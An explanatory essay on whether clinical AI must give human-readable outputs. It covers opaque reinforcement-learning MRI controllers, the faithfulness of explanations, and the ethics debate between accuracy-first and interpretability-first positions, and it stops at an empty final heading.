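# Must clinical AI produce human-readable outputs? Readability and opaque reinforcement-learning controllers in medicine

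## What a human-readable output is

A human-readable output is anything a medical AI system shows that a trained clinician can check against their own knowledge, such as an image, a measurement, an outlined lesion or a stated reason. Medical AI is software that detects disease, predicts how a patient will fare or recommends treatment, usually with a model fitted to past cases. Many of these models are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. A person cannot follow how such a model gets from input to output, even with every number in view, so it is called opaque, or a black box. Many clinicians, ethicists and regulators therefore hold that a medical system should produce human-readable outputs. Others hold that solid evidence of performance is enough, as it is for many drugs and laboratory tests.

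### One knee, handled three ways

A patient has a painful knee and a suspected tear in the meniscus, the pad of cartilage between the thigh bone and the shin bone. Ordinarily, an MRI scanner produces images, and a radiologist reads them and writes a report. A hospital could also pass those images to a model that returns "tear" and draws a box around the location. Or a learned controller could decide which measurements to take next while the patient is in the scanner, stop after a fraction of the usual number, and return only "tear, 83%" (an invented figure). Du, Dharmakumar and Tsaftaris built a controller of this kind and tested it on stored knee scans (*The MRI Scanner as a Diagnostic*, 2024). Yen, Singhal and colleagues trained one for knee, brain and prostate scans (*Adaptive Sampling of k-space in Magnetic Resonance for Rapid Pathology Prediction*, 2024).

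An MRI scanner does not take a picture directly, as *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) explains in a primer for outsiders. The scanner applies a sequence of changing magnetic fields, the body emits a faint electromagnetic signal in response, and a coil near the knee records it. Each recorded number describes a spatial frequency, which is like a pattern of stripes of a certain width and direction across the whole slice of the body. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes, and fine ones carry edges and small detail. The grid of all these numbers is called k-space. A computation called the inverse Fourier transform produces the image by adding the stripe patterns together, each at its measured strength and position. Every number in k-space depends on the entire slice, so none corresponds to the meniscus in particular, and a radiologist would learn almost nothing about the knee from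 looking at the raw grid.

A long MRI examination can exceed 30 minutes. Undersampling shortens it by measuring only part of k-space. Omitting the highest frequencies reduces the image's resolution, and skipping measurements in between causes aliasing, in which parts of the anatomy fold over one another. Reconstruction software then removes these artefacts using prior knowledge of what scans look like. Clinical scanners already work this way, and according to Zbontar and colleagues, one common technique usually makes scans two to three times faster. The image that radiologists trust is therefore computed, and it relies more on assumptions as the scanner skips more measurements.

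The controller that Du and colleagues built starts from 5% of k-space. At each step it applies the inverse Fourier transform to the data collected so far, passes the crude image to a classifier, and uses the classifier's internal features to choose the next line of k-space, up to a limit of 25%. Their subtitle calls the method "image-less", which is true in that the system reconstructs no good image for a reader, although it produces a rough one internally at every step.

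### Three demands that people run together

Someone who asks for a readable system may want a readable final output that they can check. They may want a readable intermediate, a step between input and decision that a clinician can inspect, such as a reconstructed scan or a tissue map. Or they may want a readable reason, an account of why the system decided as it did. A system can provide one of these without the others, as variations on the knee case show.

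| System | Final output to check | Intermediate to inspect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that boxes the tear on a finished scan | Yes, the box | Yes, the scan | No |
| Controller that returns only "tear, 83%" | No | A crude image, which nobody sees | No |
| The same controller, plus a full image made afterwards for the file | Yes, the image | A crude image, which nobody sees | No |
| The same controller, plus software that writes a justification | A sentence, with no scan to hold it against | A crude image, which nobody sees | Yes, but perhaps not the true one |

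The controller with the added image is the easiest to misjudge, because its answer does not come from the picture. A radiologist who sees a clean picture of a knee beside the word "tear" will naturally suppose that it does. The picture is still useful because it lets the radiologist notice and overrule a wrong answer, but it doesn't show what the controller relied on. Adding it may also lengthen the scan. Du and colleagues compared their controller with one trained to produce good images, and the two chose lines of k-space in visibly different ways.

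The box also leaves out what makes that spot count as a tear, since it marks only where the tear is supposed to be. In *A Framework for Interpretability in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Wang, Karaman and colleagues (2024) ask whether a person can tell where in the image the decisive features lie, what those features look like, what physical fact they correspond to, how the model produces its output, and what anyone should do about it. Which of these matter most depends on the task. For a first screen of the retina in people with diabetes, Wang and colleagues put location first and see little value in the physical meaning of the features, because doctors already understand the disease well. For a tool that helps diagnose breast cancer, they also want features that a radiologist recognises, since mammography has a standard vocabulary of masses, calcifications and distortions.

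Readability also depends on the reader. A tissue map that a knee radiologist understands at a glance may mean little to a family doctor. For this reason, Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* that transparency is a relation between a system and its users, and can't be established by examining the model alone. They reviewed 68 studies that set out to make imaging models transparent. Only 30 named the intended users, and only 3 tested the result with them. Most claims of readability in that literature are therefore developers' guesses about what a clinician would find readable.

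### The track record as a substitute

A doctor who receives only "tear, 83%" cannot check that answer and must rely on how the system has performed on other patients. Medicine already accepts this elsewhere. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) compare it to laboratory testing, where doctors know the chemistry by which a blood test works but cannot explain any single result. They distinguish understanding how a system reaches its conclusions in general from understanding which features drove one prediction. They think general understanding may be enough for some uses, while riskier ones will regularly need both. An opaque controller compares poorly with a blood test because doctors lack even a general understanding of how it reaches its conclusions.

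The usual summary of a diagnostic model's track record is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy can mislead when a disease is rare. In the test data of Du and colleagues, 11.1% of the image slices showed a tear, so a program that always answered "no tear" would be right on almost 89% of them but have an AUROC of 0.5.

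AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, which would turn 83% into 41.5%, leaves it unchanged. Even when the AUROC is high, a doctor who sees 83% therefore can't assume that 83 of every 100 patients with that score have a tear. Developers have to check separately that the scores match the actual rates, a property called calibration.

### Explanations, and whether they are true of the model

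Amann and colleagues define explainability as the characteristic that allows a person to reconstruct why a system arrived at its prediction, and they note that other writers use "interpretability" and "transparency" for the same thing. It is clearer to distinguish interpretability from explanation. Interpretability is a property of the model, the degree to which a person can follow its computation. An explanation is an account of a decision, and it can come from outside the model.

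A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model is finished. The best-known kind in imaging is the saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the score. A model is interpretable by design when its own computation passes through steps a person can read. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each of a few patient characteristics by a published weight and adds up the results. Amann and colleagues expect models like this to give more accurate explanations, in general, than post hoc methods. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs testing in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an essay about language software whose distinctions also apply here. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which some networks emphasise parts of their input. Researchers thought those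 weights showed the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on this.

The test should look for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. Suppose a developer trains a text generator on radiologists' reports and attaches it to the knee controller. It will write that a bright line reaches the surface of the meniscus, because that is how radiologists describe tears, regardless of what the controller did with its k-space lines. The sentence may be correct about the knee, but it is worthless as an account of the controller. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can deceive users about how a model works.

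An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its output can still help a clinician who also has the scan, if it points to the right spot. But it won't help catch a model that is right for a bad reason. Amann and colleagues describe a model at Mount Sinai hospital in New York that sorted high-risk from lower-risk patients very well from their X-rays but failed elsewhere, because it had picked up traces of the X-ray machine that the hospital used for its intensive-care patients. An explanation would have exposed this only if it was faithful to what the model relied on.

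Clinicians cannot certify that an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer. A more direct test is to erase the part of the input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests in every case, so they propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying methods as faithful or unfaithful. Measuring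 faithfulness remains an open problem. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Reinforcement learning, by way of a dose

This gets harder when the system makes a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software to choose actions in sequence to maximize the total of a numerical reward. *Applications of machine learning in decision analysis for dose management for dofetilide* gives a small medical example. Dofetilide is a drug for irregular heart rhythm that some patients have to stop soon after starting it. The *state* is the information the software has about the patient, here which of eight groups the patient belongs to. The *action* is to continue the same dose or decrease it. The *reward* is −10 if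 the dose is the last before the patient stops the drug, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps each state to an action.

In this example the whole policy fits in a table of eight rows and two columns. Each cell holds a number, Q, that estimates the total reward to expect after taking that action in that state. All cells start at 0, and after each dose the software adjusts one of them:

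Q(new) = Q(old) + α × [reward + γ × Q(next state, next action) − Q(old)]

Here α, set to 0.1, is the size of the adjustment, and γ, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 1, is the weight given to future outcomes. Suppose a patient in group 5 continues the dose and then has to stop the drug. The cell for "group 5, continue" moves from 0 to −1. Later, a patient in group 3 continues without harm, moves into group 5 and continues again. With γ at 1, the cell for "group 3, continue" becomes 0.1 × (0 − 1), or −0.1. The value is now slightly negative, even though the dose in group 3 did no harm, because continuing led to group 5, where continuing had already been penalised. Over many patients, penalties spread to the earlier decisions that led to them, and the finished policy picks the cell with the higher value in each row.

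A cardiologist can read all sixteen cells and dispute any of them, provided that someone can explain what sort of patient belongs in group 5. That explanation can't be taken for granted, because a clustering algorithm formed the groups from the patients' clinical features.

When there are too many states to list in a table, a neural network replaces the table. The knee controller's policy network has 11 million parameters, and its state consists of unnamed features that another network learned. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that in treatment the state is at best an imperfect record of the patient's condition, so even a perfectly readable state may omit information that mattered at the bedside.

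RL actions are also hard to explain because they form a sequence. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that one can explain a single prediction from the input and the model, whereas the cause of an RL action may lie in the past or the future. In their example, software moving through a grid turns right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and the blue lock is on that side. Similarly, a controller on a ward might withhold fluid at noon because of a drug given at nine or a dose it will choose at six. A saliency map of the noon readings would show neither. Delayed reward makes the cause even harder to trace because, as *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, the most important actions may earn no reward of their own. After training, the software has preferences among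 actions but no record of how they arose. Some designers avoid the problem by learning a policy in the form of rules, a decision tree or an equation. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classes this as intrinsic explanation, the RL counterpart of interpretability by design.

How much any of this matters in practice depends on what the controller has the authority to do. An advisory controller recommends an action and a clinician decides, while a closed-loop controller acts without anyone's approval. The same policy can serve in either role. *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach* describes software that learns, on simulated patients, to dose the anaesthetic propofol. It earns more reward the closer it keeps a brain-wave index of anaesthetic depth to its target. Such a policy could display a suggested rate to the anaesthetist or control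 the pump itself. Zhao holds that the more immediate and irreversible an action is, the more evidence should be required. The role also changes how a readable output is useful. It can help a clinician decide whether to refuse a recommendation, but in a closed loop it mostly helps whoever supervises the machine or later works out what went wrong. The knee controller combines the two roles. It would choose its k-space lines during the scan without anyone approving each one, and its diagnosis would go to a doctor as a preliminary result.

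## Arguments for and against requiring readability

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists disagree about whether a clinical system has to be readable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) searched six databases and analysed 34 publications that argue for or against this requirement. It found no consensus, and no movement towards one over the six years the publications span. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Alex John London recur on opposite sides. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four established principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) when they are applied to AI, while London puts accuracy first. Most of the debate concerns software that diagnoses disease or predicts risk, but the same arguments apply to learned controllers, where some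 become stronger and others weaker.

### Catching errors, and the asthma case

Defenders of readability usually argue first that it helps people catch errors. A model learns whatever patterns its training records contain, including ones that would be dangerous to act on. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals won't expose such a pattern, because it holds in those records too. A person who can read the model might spot it. Defenders conclude that a system should be readable wherever its mistakes could harm patients.

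Supporters of requiring readability usually cite Caruana and colleagues (2015), who wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Models trained on hospital records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals tended to send patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care, not the asthma, lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could safely go home would have withheld that care from them. Caruana and colleagues preferred a more transparent model to a more accurate neural network because they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

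According to Blackman and Veerapen, London draws a different lesson from this case. The data could show how likely a patient is to die with the care that hospitals usually provide, and the prediction was correct for that question. It was wrong only as an estimate of the risk without that care. London adds that with fuller treatment records, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous for patients who don't receive intensive care. He wants developers to specify the decision that a system supports and validate it for that decision alone.

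London is right about what went wrong, but someone first had to notice it. The asthma pattern would have improved the model's score on held-out records, and a trial in which the scores decided admissions would have revealed the problem only by harming patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that developers can discard a clinically implausible model before a trial begins if they can see which factors it uses. The asthma case is therefore a good reason for developers and auditors to read a model before anyone relies on it, but a weaker reason for showing every doctor an explanation with every prediction. A doctor who saw "low risk" and "asthma" side by side for one patient might catch the mistake or might defer to the model, and Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that clinicians struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate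 ones.

### Rudin's case for models that need no explaining

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision until its developer has shown that no interpretable model can match it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise her reasoning in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. An explanation added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and a model that is interpretable by design can often perform just as well, particularly on data whose variables already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Cinà and colleagues mention a model for predicting stroke, built by Letham, Rudin and others, that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods and as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use.

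Many people assume that readability reduces accuracy. The US defence research agency DARPA wrote of an "inherent tension" between the two when it announced its programme on explainable AI in 2016. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that requiring readability cannot improve the best achievable accuracy. Readable algorithms are a subset of all the algorithms that could perform a task, so the best readable one can at most equal the best overall.

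That is true of the best algorithms that could exist, but developers have to search for a good one with limited data. A constraint can help the search by keeping the model from fitting quirks of its training records, a problem called overfitting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that developers can already control overfitting by holding back part of the data for testing. This catches quirks that differ between the training data and the held-back data but misses any that both share, as the asthma case shows.

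Rudin's argument is weaker for images, because individual pixels mean nothing on their own, although she and Joanna Radin cite imaging studies in which models were constrained to be readable with little loss of accuracy. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) distinguishes two versions of interpretability by design. The strong version restricts developers to simple models, which he thinks may not be feasible in medicine. The moderate version combines a deep network with parts that a person can read, and he considers it the most promising answer to opacity. His example is a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases. Raw k-space data is harder still, so a developer following Rudin would first have to turn it into a picture or map that a person can inspect.

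### Consent, accountability and fair shares

Some arguments for readability would hold even if it caught no errors. One is that patients should understand a treatment before they agree to it. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, expect AI systems to surpass doctors eventually, and argue that doctors will then have a professional obligation to align their verdicts with the systems'. If the system is opaque, the doctor cannot give the reasons for the verdict she passes on, and the patient cannot weigh those reasons against his own values. Some critics see this as a return to medical paternalism.

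Opponents reply that consent has never required knowledge of mechanisms. A patient who takes lithium needs to know its benefits and side effects, but nobody can tell him exactly how it steadies his mood. Blackman and Veerapen add the examples of idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and diagnoses of exclusion, which doctors reach by ruling out the alternatives. They found no literature that questions whether patients with these diagnoses can consent to treatment, and they suspect a double standard. Grote, who favours interpretable models, also doubts that patients need explanations of individual outputs. He would rather have the doctor or a consent form tell them how the system works in general.

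Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about treatment recommendations. Either the doctor has other grounds for the treatment and can explain those, or she has none and so couldn't judge the system's explanation anyway. This leaves out the common situation in which a doctor can judge what the system shows her, even though she could not have explained the diagnosis without it. A radiologist may overlook a small tear but recognise it at once when a box marks the spot, because confirming a finding is easier than making it.

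Opaque systems also make accountability harder, because doctors have to answer for their decisions but can examine only a system's track record when it contradicts them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 92% of cases, a doctor does so in 85%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 21% of cases, and the system will be right in two-thirds of those. If the doctor sees only the system's answer, her best policy is always to defer, but she will then be wrong in the other third. A readable output might help her identify those cases.

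Blackman and Veerapen argue that using an opaque system is not in itself a failure of a doctor's duty, and they compare it to following a clinical practice guideline. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, since few doctors check the research behind every guideline they follow. But a doctor who doubts a guideline can usually look up the evidence for it, whereas with an opaque model she can only look at evidence of how often it has been right.

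Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, consider patients competing for a scarce resource, such as a donated liver. They agree with London that accuracy matters for outcomes, since better predictions let hospitals do more good with the same number of livers. But they hold that a fair allocation also needs a fair procedure, in which people can learn the reasons for a decision, check it for bias and hold someone to account. An opaque score that moves a patient down the waiting list makes this impossible, so they conclude that fairness requires explainability in such cases.

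Blackman and Veerapen reply that a person can take the score into account, make the decision and give reasons for it. They add that biased training data affects readable models as much as opaque ones. Their reply works if a transplant committee weighs other considerations, but if the committee simply follows the ranking, its only reason is a score it cannot explain. Greater accuracy could answer the argument from errors but not Rueda and colleagues' argument, because the committee owes a reason to the patient it turns down even if its ranking saves the most lives. However, Rueda and colleagues' argument applies only where patients compete, and most diagnoses involve no competition.

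### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knows

London argues that if thorough testing justifies using an unexplained treatment, it also justifies using an unexplained model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and psychiatrists have used lithium for decades without knowing why it helps. Medical theories, by contrast, have often been misleading. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because a less accurate test misses disease in some people and sends healthy people for needless procedures.

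Durán and Jongsma (2021) hold a similar position, which Grote calls reliabilism. On their view, doctors may use a system once others have established its reliability and clinical benefit, even if it is unclear how a drug acts on the body or how a model computes its output. Doctors' reasoning can be opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, observe that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons after the fact. Someone who accepts a colleague's unexplained hunch can hardly reject a model just for being opaque.

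The analogy with drugs becomes doubtful when a system moves from one hospital to another. A lithium tablet has the same composition everywhere, but a trained model's inputs vary even when the model itself stays the same. The next hospital may label its data differently, treat different patients or use another make of camera, and the model may malfunction as a result. Computer scientists call such a change distribution shift, and Grote considers deep networks especially vulnerable to it because they take in so many variables. Blackman and Veerapen quote his example of a model for diabetic eye disease that surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

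Some models, like the one at Mount Sinai, had learned the wrong thing from the start. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), whose study Grote discusses, examined networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

Drugs do not transfer perfectly either. Cinà and colleagues note that clinical trials often enrol unrepresentative patients. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a doctor can compare her patient with those in a model's training data, much as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They also argue that a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings. The difference between drugs and models is therefore mainly a reason to retest a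 model at each hospital and keep monitoring it. London would similarly limit each system to validated uses and audit its performance over time. Readability has a more modest benefit, as it may help an auditor find a rule about shoulder position before it does any damage.

Repeated testing matters even more for a learned controller, because each action affects what it observes next. If an unfamiliar scanner leads the knee controller to pick an unhelpful line of k-space, the controller has poorer data for choosing the next line, and errors can accumulate.

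The analogy is also weak because a doctor chooses which patients receive a drug. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that a doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but does know why she is giving it to this patient. She could decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, the doctor cannot see such reasons. The objection applies more strongly to a controller that sets doses than to a diagnostic system, which resembles a laboratory test more than a prescriber.

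Cinà and colleagues add that medicine does not treat all of its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the user has to understand how the machine can fail. Cinà and colleagues also see ignorance of a drug's mechanism as a problem to solve, not a model for handling new technology. London cites the high failure rate of experimental drugs to show how unreliable medical theory is, but they think the same failure rate suggests that hospitals should be wary of starting slow, expensive trials of tools that nobody understands.

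### Explanations that reassure without informing

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) object specifically to explanations of single cases. According to Cinà and colleagues, they accept that explanation methods can be useful for studying a model's behaviour across many patients. For one patient, however, the user often has no way to judge whether the explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. Suppose a coloured map highlights a kidney on a scan. The doctor assumes that the model recognised the kidney, although it may have responded to something else in the same area. She becomes more confident in the model's answer without learning anything about whether it is right.

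Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability but share this doubt, citing Babic and colleagues (2021) and Ghassemi and colleagues. An explanation that only approximates the model gives the doctor one more thing to be unsure about. In their example, software marks the features of a breast scan that led to a high-risk result. If the doctor disagrees with the result, the marks give her little reason to change her mind. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its answer, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the answer is good. They complain that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explanation and neglected justification, which a doctor needs when deciding whether to act.

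Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection depends on the kind of data, because an entry in a patient's record usually means something by itself, while a single pixel does not. If software lists body-mass index and blood glucose as the main factors in a prediction, a doctor can consider whether that is sensible and weigh it against her other evidence. She already does this when a scan suggests an infected mass but the blood tests show no sign of infection. Some users misread explanations, but Cinà and colleagues point out that researchers often misuse p-values too, and this is not usually treated as a reason to abandon significance tests.

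Even a meaningful variable can mislead people about causes. *Explainable AI in healthcare* notes that many stakeholders want causal explanations, and Cinà and colleagues accept that an explanation of a model reveals causes only if the model is causal. The low weight on asthma accurately described the records but would have been a disastrous guide to treatment. London therefore worries that readable models may tempt people to intervene on mere associations.

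Cinà and colleagues' reasoning implies that systems that work from k-space are poor candidates for case-by-case explanation, because a highlighted line of k-space means even less to a doctor than a highlighted pixel. But Ghassemi, Babic and their co-authors are criticising explanations added to opaque models, not readability in general. Grote counts Babic and colleagues, along with Rudin, among those who would use models that are interpretable by design. The criticism also doesn't apply to a reconstructed image or an outlined tear, since a radiologist can check it against the anatomy without knowing anything about the model.

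### Counting the errors that remain

Hatherley and colleagues answer London by appealing, as he does, to the welfare of patients. A diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor uses it, and experts tend to reject advice from algorithms even when it has a good record, especially if the algorithm seems opaque to them. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better outcomes than a more accurate one that they ignore, and insisting on the more accurate system anyway might itself be a lethal prejudice. This gives developers a reason to accommodate the aversion even if it is irrational.

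High accuracy also matters less for some tasks than others. Some of the pathologists whom Cai and colleagues interviewed wanted a tool only to point out suspicious regions. They felt it did not have to be very accurate, since they would look at each region themselves.

A Danish trial shows that an accurate model can fail to help its users. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a model that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to likely cardiac arrests without giving a reason. On recorded calls, it had recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial on live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers who worked alone. They seem to have disregarded many of the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may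 have contributed, but no study has examined the dispatchers' reasons, and inadequate training or false alarms could equally have been responsible.

Simple arithmetic makes the dispute between London and Hatherley more precise. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and *w* the share of its right answers that the clinician wrongly overturns. Then:

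final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e(1 − c) is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the clinician misses the error, and (1 − e)w is the share in which the clinician replaces the AI's correct answer with a wrong one. The table applies the formula to 1,000 cases, using invented numbers.

| System | AI errors | Errors caught | Right answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
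| Opaque: e = 8%, c = 10%, w = 0.5% | 80 | 8 | 4.6 | about 77 |
| Readable: e = 10%, c = 40%, w = 1% | 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 |
| Readable: e = 10%, c = 40%, w = 2% | 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |

The readable system makes 20 more errors than the opaque one, but fewer remain after clinicians review the outputs if they overturn less than about 1.8% of its right answers. London and Hatherley could therefore each be right about different systems, depending on *c* and *w*, which researchers can measure in experiments with clinicians.

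Under this formula, a clinician's review lowers the error rate only if ec is larger than (1 − e)w. With e at 10% and c at 40%, she can overturn up to 4.4% of the right answers before she does more harm than good. If the system improves until e is 1%, and she still catches 40% of its errors, that limit falls to 0.4%. So as a system becomes more accurate, showing doctors something that leads them to second-guess it is more likely to do net harm.

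This calculation assumes that the question has only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. It also treats all errors as equally bad. A missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary follow-up scan, so a real comparison would have to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

In a closed loop nobody reviews the individual actions, so *c* and *w* are both zero and the final error is *e*. Judged by outcomes, London's emphasis on accuracy should therefore be most convincing for closed-loop controllers. Yet Blackman and Veerapen, who reject most arguments for requiring explainability, find the case against *autonomous* black boxes compelling. Their defence of opaque systems repeatedly relies on a person who combines the output with other knowledge and can give reasons for the decision, and a closed loop has no such person.

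### Matching the requirement to the use

Recent authors have mostly moved away from a single rule for all medical AI. Hildt compares four decision-support tools and concludes that the importance of explainability varies considerably with the tool and its setting, while evidence about its effects is scarce. Cinà and colleagues suggest that software for speeding up image reconstruction might need no explanation, but a tool that predicts complications might need one so that doctors can assess the reasons for a predicted risk. They still want closer oversight of AI than of other medical interventions because AI can spread very quickly, disadvantage particular groups of patients and become less reliable when its inputs change.

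Raghupathi (2026), in *Explainability in Deep Learning in Healthcare and Medicine*, argues that how much a system should explain depends on its task. Systems used in clinical reasoning, such as diagnosing disease or selecting a cancer treatment, should offer comprehensive explanations, because the doctor remains responsible and has to combine the system's advice with everything else known about the patient. For supporting functions such as scheduling appointments or preprocessing images, Raghupathi considers it enough to validate and monitor performance. Early-warning systems fall in between and should give staff a brief reason for each alert. In an emergency, a full explanation should wait until afterwards, since reading it would delay treatment.

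Raghupathi's example of such an emergency is cardiac arrest, but the Copenhagen trial raises some doubt about it. The dispatchers in that trial received an alert without an explanation and apparently paid it little attention. Amann and colleagues, in an analysis that Hildt cites, suggest that an explanation could have increased the dispatchers' trust and compliance. A very short cue, perhaps the caller's words that set off the alert, might satisfy both sides, and Raghupathi allows for streamlined indicators when time is short. But Raghupathi derives these recommendations from systems theory and does not test them against patient outcomes.

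Image-less controllers are hard to place in a scheme like this. Choosing the next line of k-space resembles image preprocessing, which Raghupathi would leave unexplained as long as someone monitors the results. Returning "tear, 83%" is a diagnosis, and Raghupathi would require a full explanation for it. In an ordinary scanner the finished image separates the two tasks, so a hospital can apply a different standard to each. The knee controller performs both in one process. If a hospital exempts the controller's choice of measurements from readability requirements, the radiologist may have no adequate scan to check the diagnosis against.

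## Simulations of diagnosis from MRI signal without an image

The strongest technical case for leaving out a readable intermediate comes from simulated MRI scans, in which software diagnoses disease from a small part of the scanner's signal without producing an image. This research grew out of attempts to get better images from shorter scans. In *Active MR k-space Sampling with Reinforcement Learning*, Pineda, Basu and colleagues (2020) trained a controller to choose one line, or column, of the k-space grid at a time. It based each choice on the image reconstructed so far, and its reward was the resulting improvement in the image, measured against the image from the complete scan. On stored knee scans, this gave more accurate images than picking lines at random or working outwards from the lowest frequencies.

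Bakker, van Hoof and Welling used a similar loop with a different learning method in *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (2020). They based the reward on structural similarity, a score that compares small patches of two images. A greedy controller, which considers only the immediate gain from the next line, did nearly as well as one that planned ahead. Du and colleagues later adopted the greedy approach for diagnosis.

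Image similarity is an imperfect goal for a diagnostic scan, because a tear may occupy only a few pixels and hardly affect a score computed over the whole image. Yen and colleagues cite a 2019 reconstruction contest in which abnormalities began to go missing from images made from 12.5% of k-space. Ayzenberg, Abu-Hussein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomical Token Uncertainty for Transformer-Guided Active MRI Acquisition* that the usual similarity scores can also agree poorly with radiologists' judgement of an image. Some researchers still train controllers for image quality, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did in *MASC* for simulated scans of hips with metal implants, which distort the image.

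In 2023, Singhal and colleagues presented EMRT, a method that aims to diagnose without producing an image. As Yen and colleagues describe it, EMRT trains a classifier on incomplete k-space data, tries many random patterns of lines, and uses the pattern that gives the best diagnoses for every patient. In 2024, Yen and colleagues trained a controller called ASMR (Adaptive Sampling for Magnetic Resonance), which chooses the lines separately for each patient as the data come in. Du and colleagues also trained a controller that does this in 2024.

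### One simulated scan, line by line

To simulate scans for their 2024 controller, Du and colleagues cropped stored knee images to 320 × 320 pixels and transformed them back into k-space, giving 320 lines per slice. Each simulated scan begins with 16 randomly chosen lines (5%). The software hides the other 304 and reveals each one only when the controller selects it.

The state is the set of lines measured so far. A classifier already trained on incomplete data turns these lines into features for the policy network. The action is the choice of the next line, which the policy network makes by assigning a probability to each remaining line.

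The reward for each new line is the amount by which it reduces the classifier's error, measured by cross-entropy. For one slice, cross-entropy is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, which is taken from a stored label during training. Suppose the slice shows a tear and a new line raises the classifier's probability of a tear from 0.50 to 0.60. Cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.51, so the reward is 0.18. If the line instead lowered the probability to 0.45, the reward would be about −0.11. Yen and colleagues use ln(p) as the reward after each line, instead of the change in it. These rewards add up over the scan, so the total reward is higher when their controller reaches the right answer early.

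The policy then has to change so that useful lines become more likely. At each step of training, the software tries eight lines on the same slice and compares their rewards:

update ∝ sum over the eight lines of (Rᵢ − R̄) × ∇ ln π(i)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for line i, R̄ is the average reward of the eight lines, and π(i) is the probability the policy gave line i. The term ∇ ln π(i) is the direction to adjust the policy network's numbers to make line i more likely. The update therefore makes lines with above-average rewards more likely and lines with below-average rewards less likely. The software can compare the lines' rewards because the complete scan is already on file.

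At test time, the trained controller has no label or reward. It adds one line at a time until it has chosen 64, which brings the total to 80 lines, or 25% of k-space. Du and colleagues also allow it to stop sooner, once it meets a reliability criterion set by the user, such as a confidence level. A hospital that relied on early stopping would need calibrated scores, because an overconfident controller would stop too soon.

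### What "image-less" means

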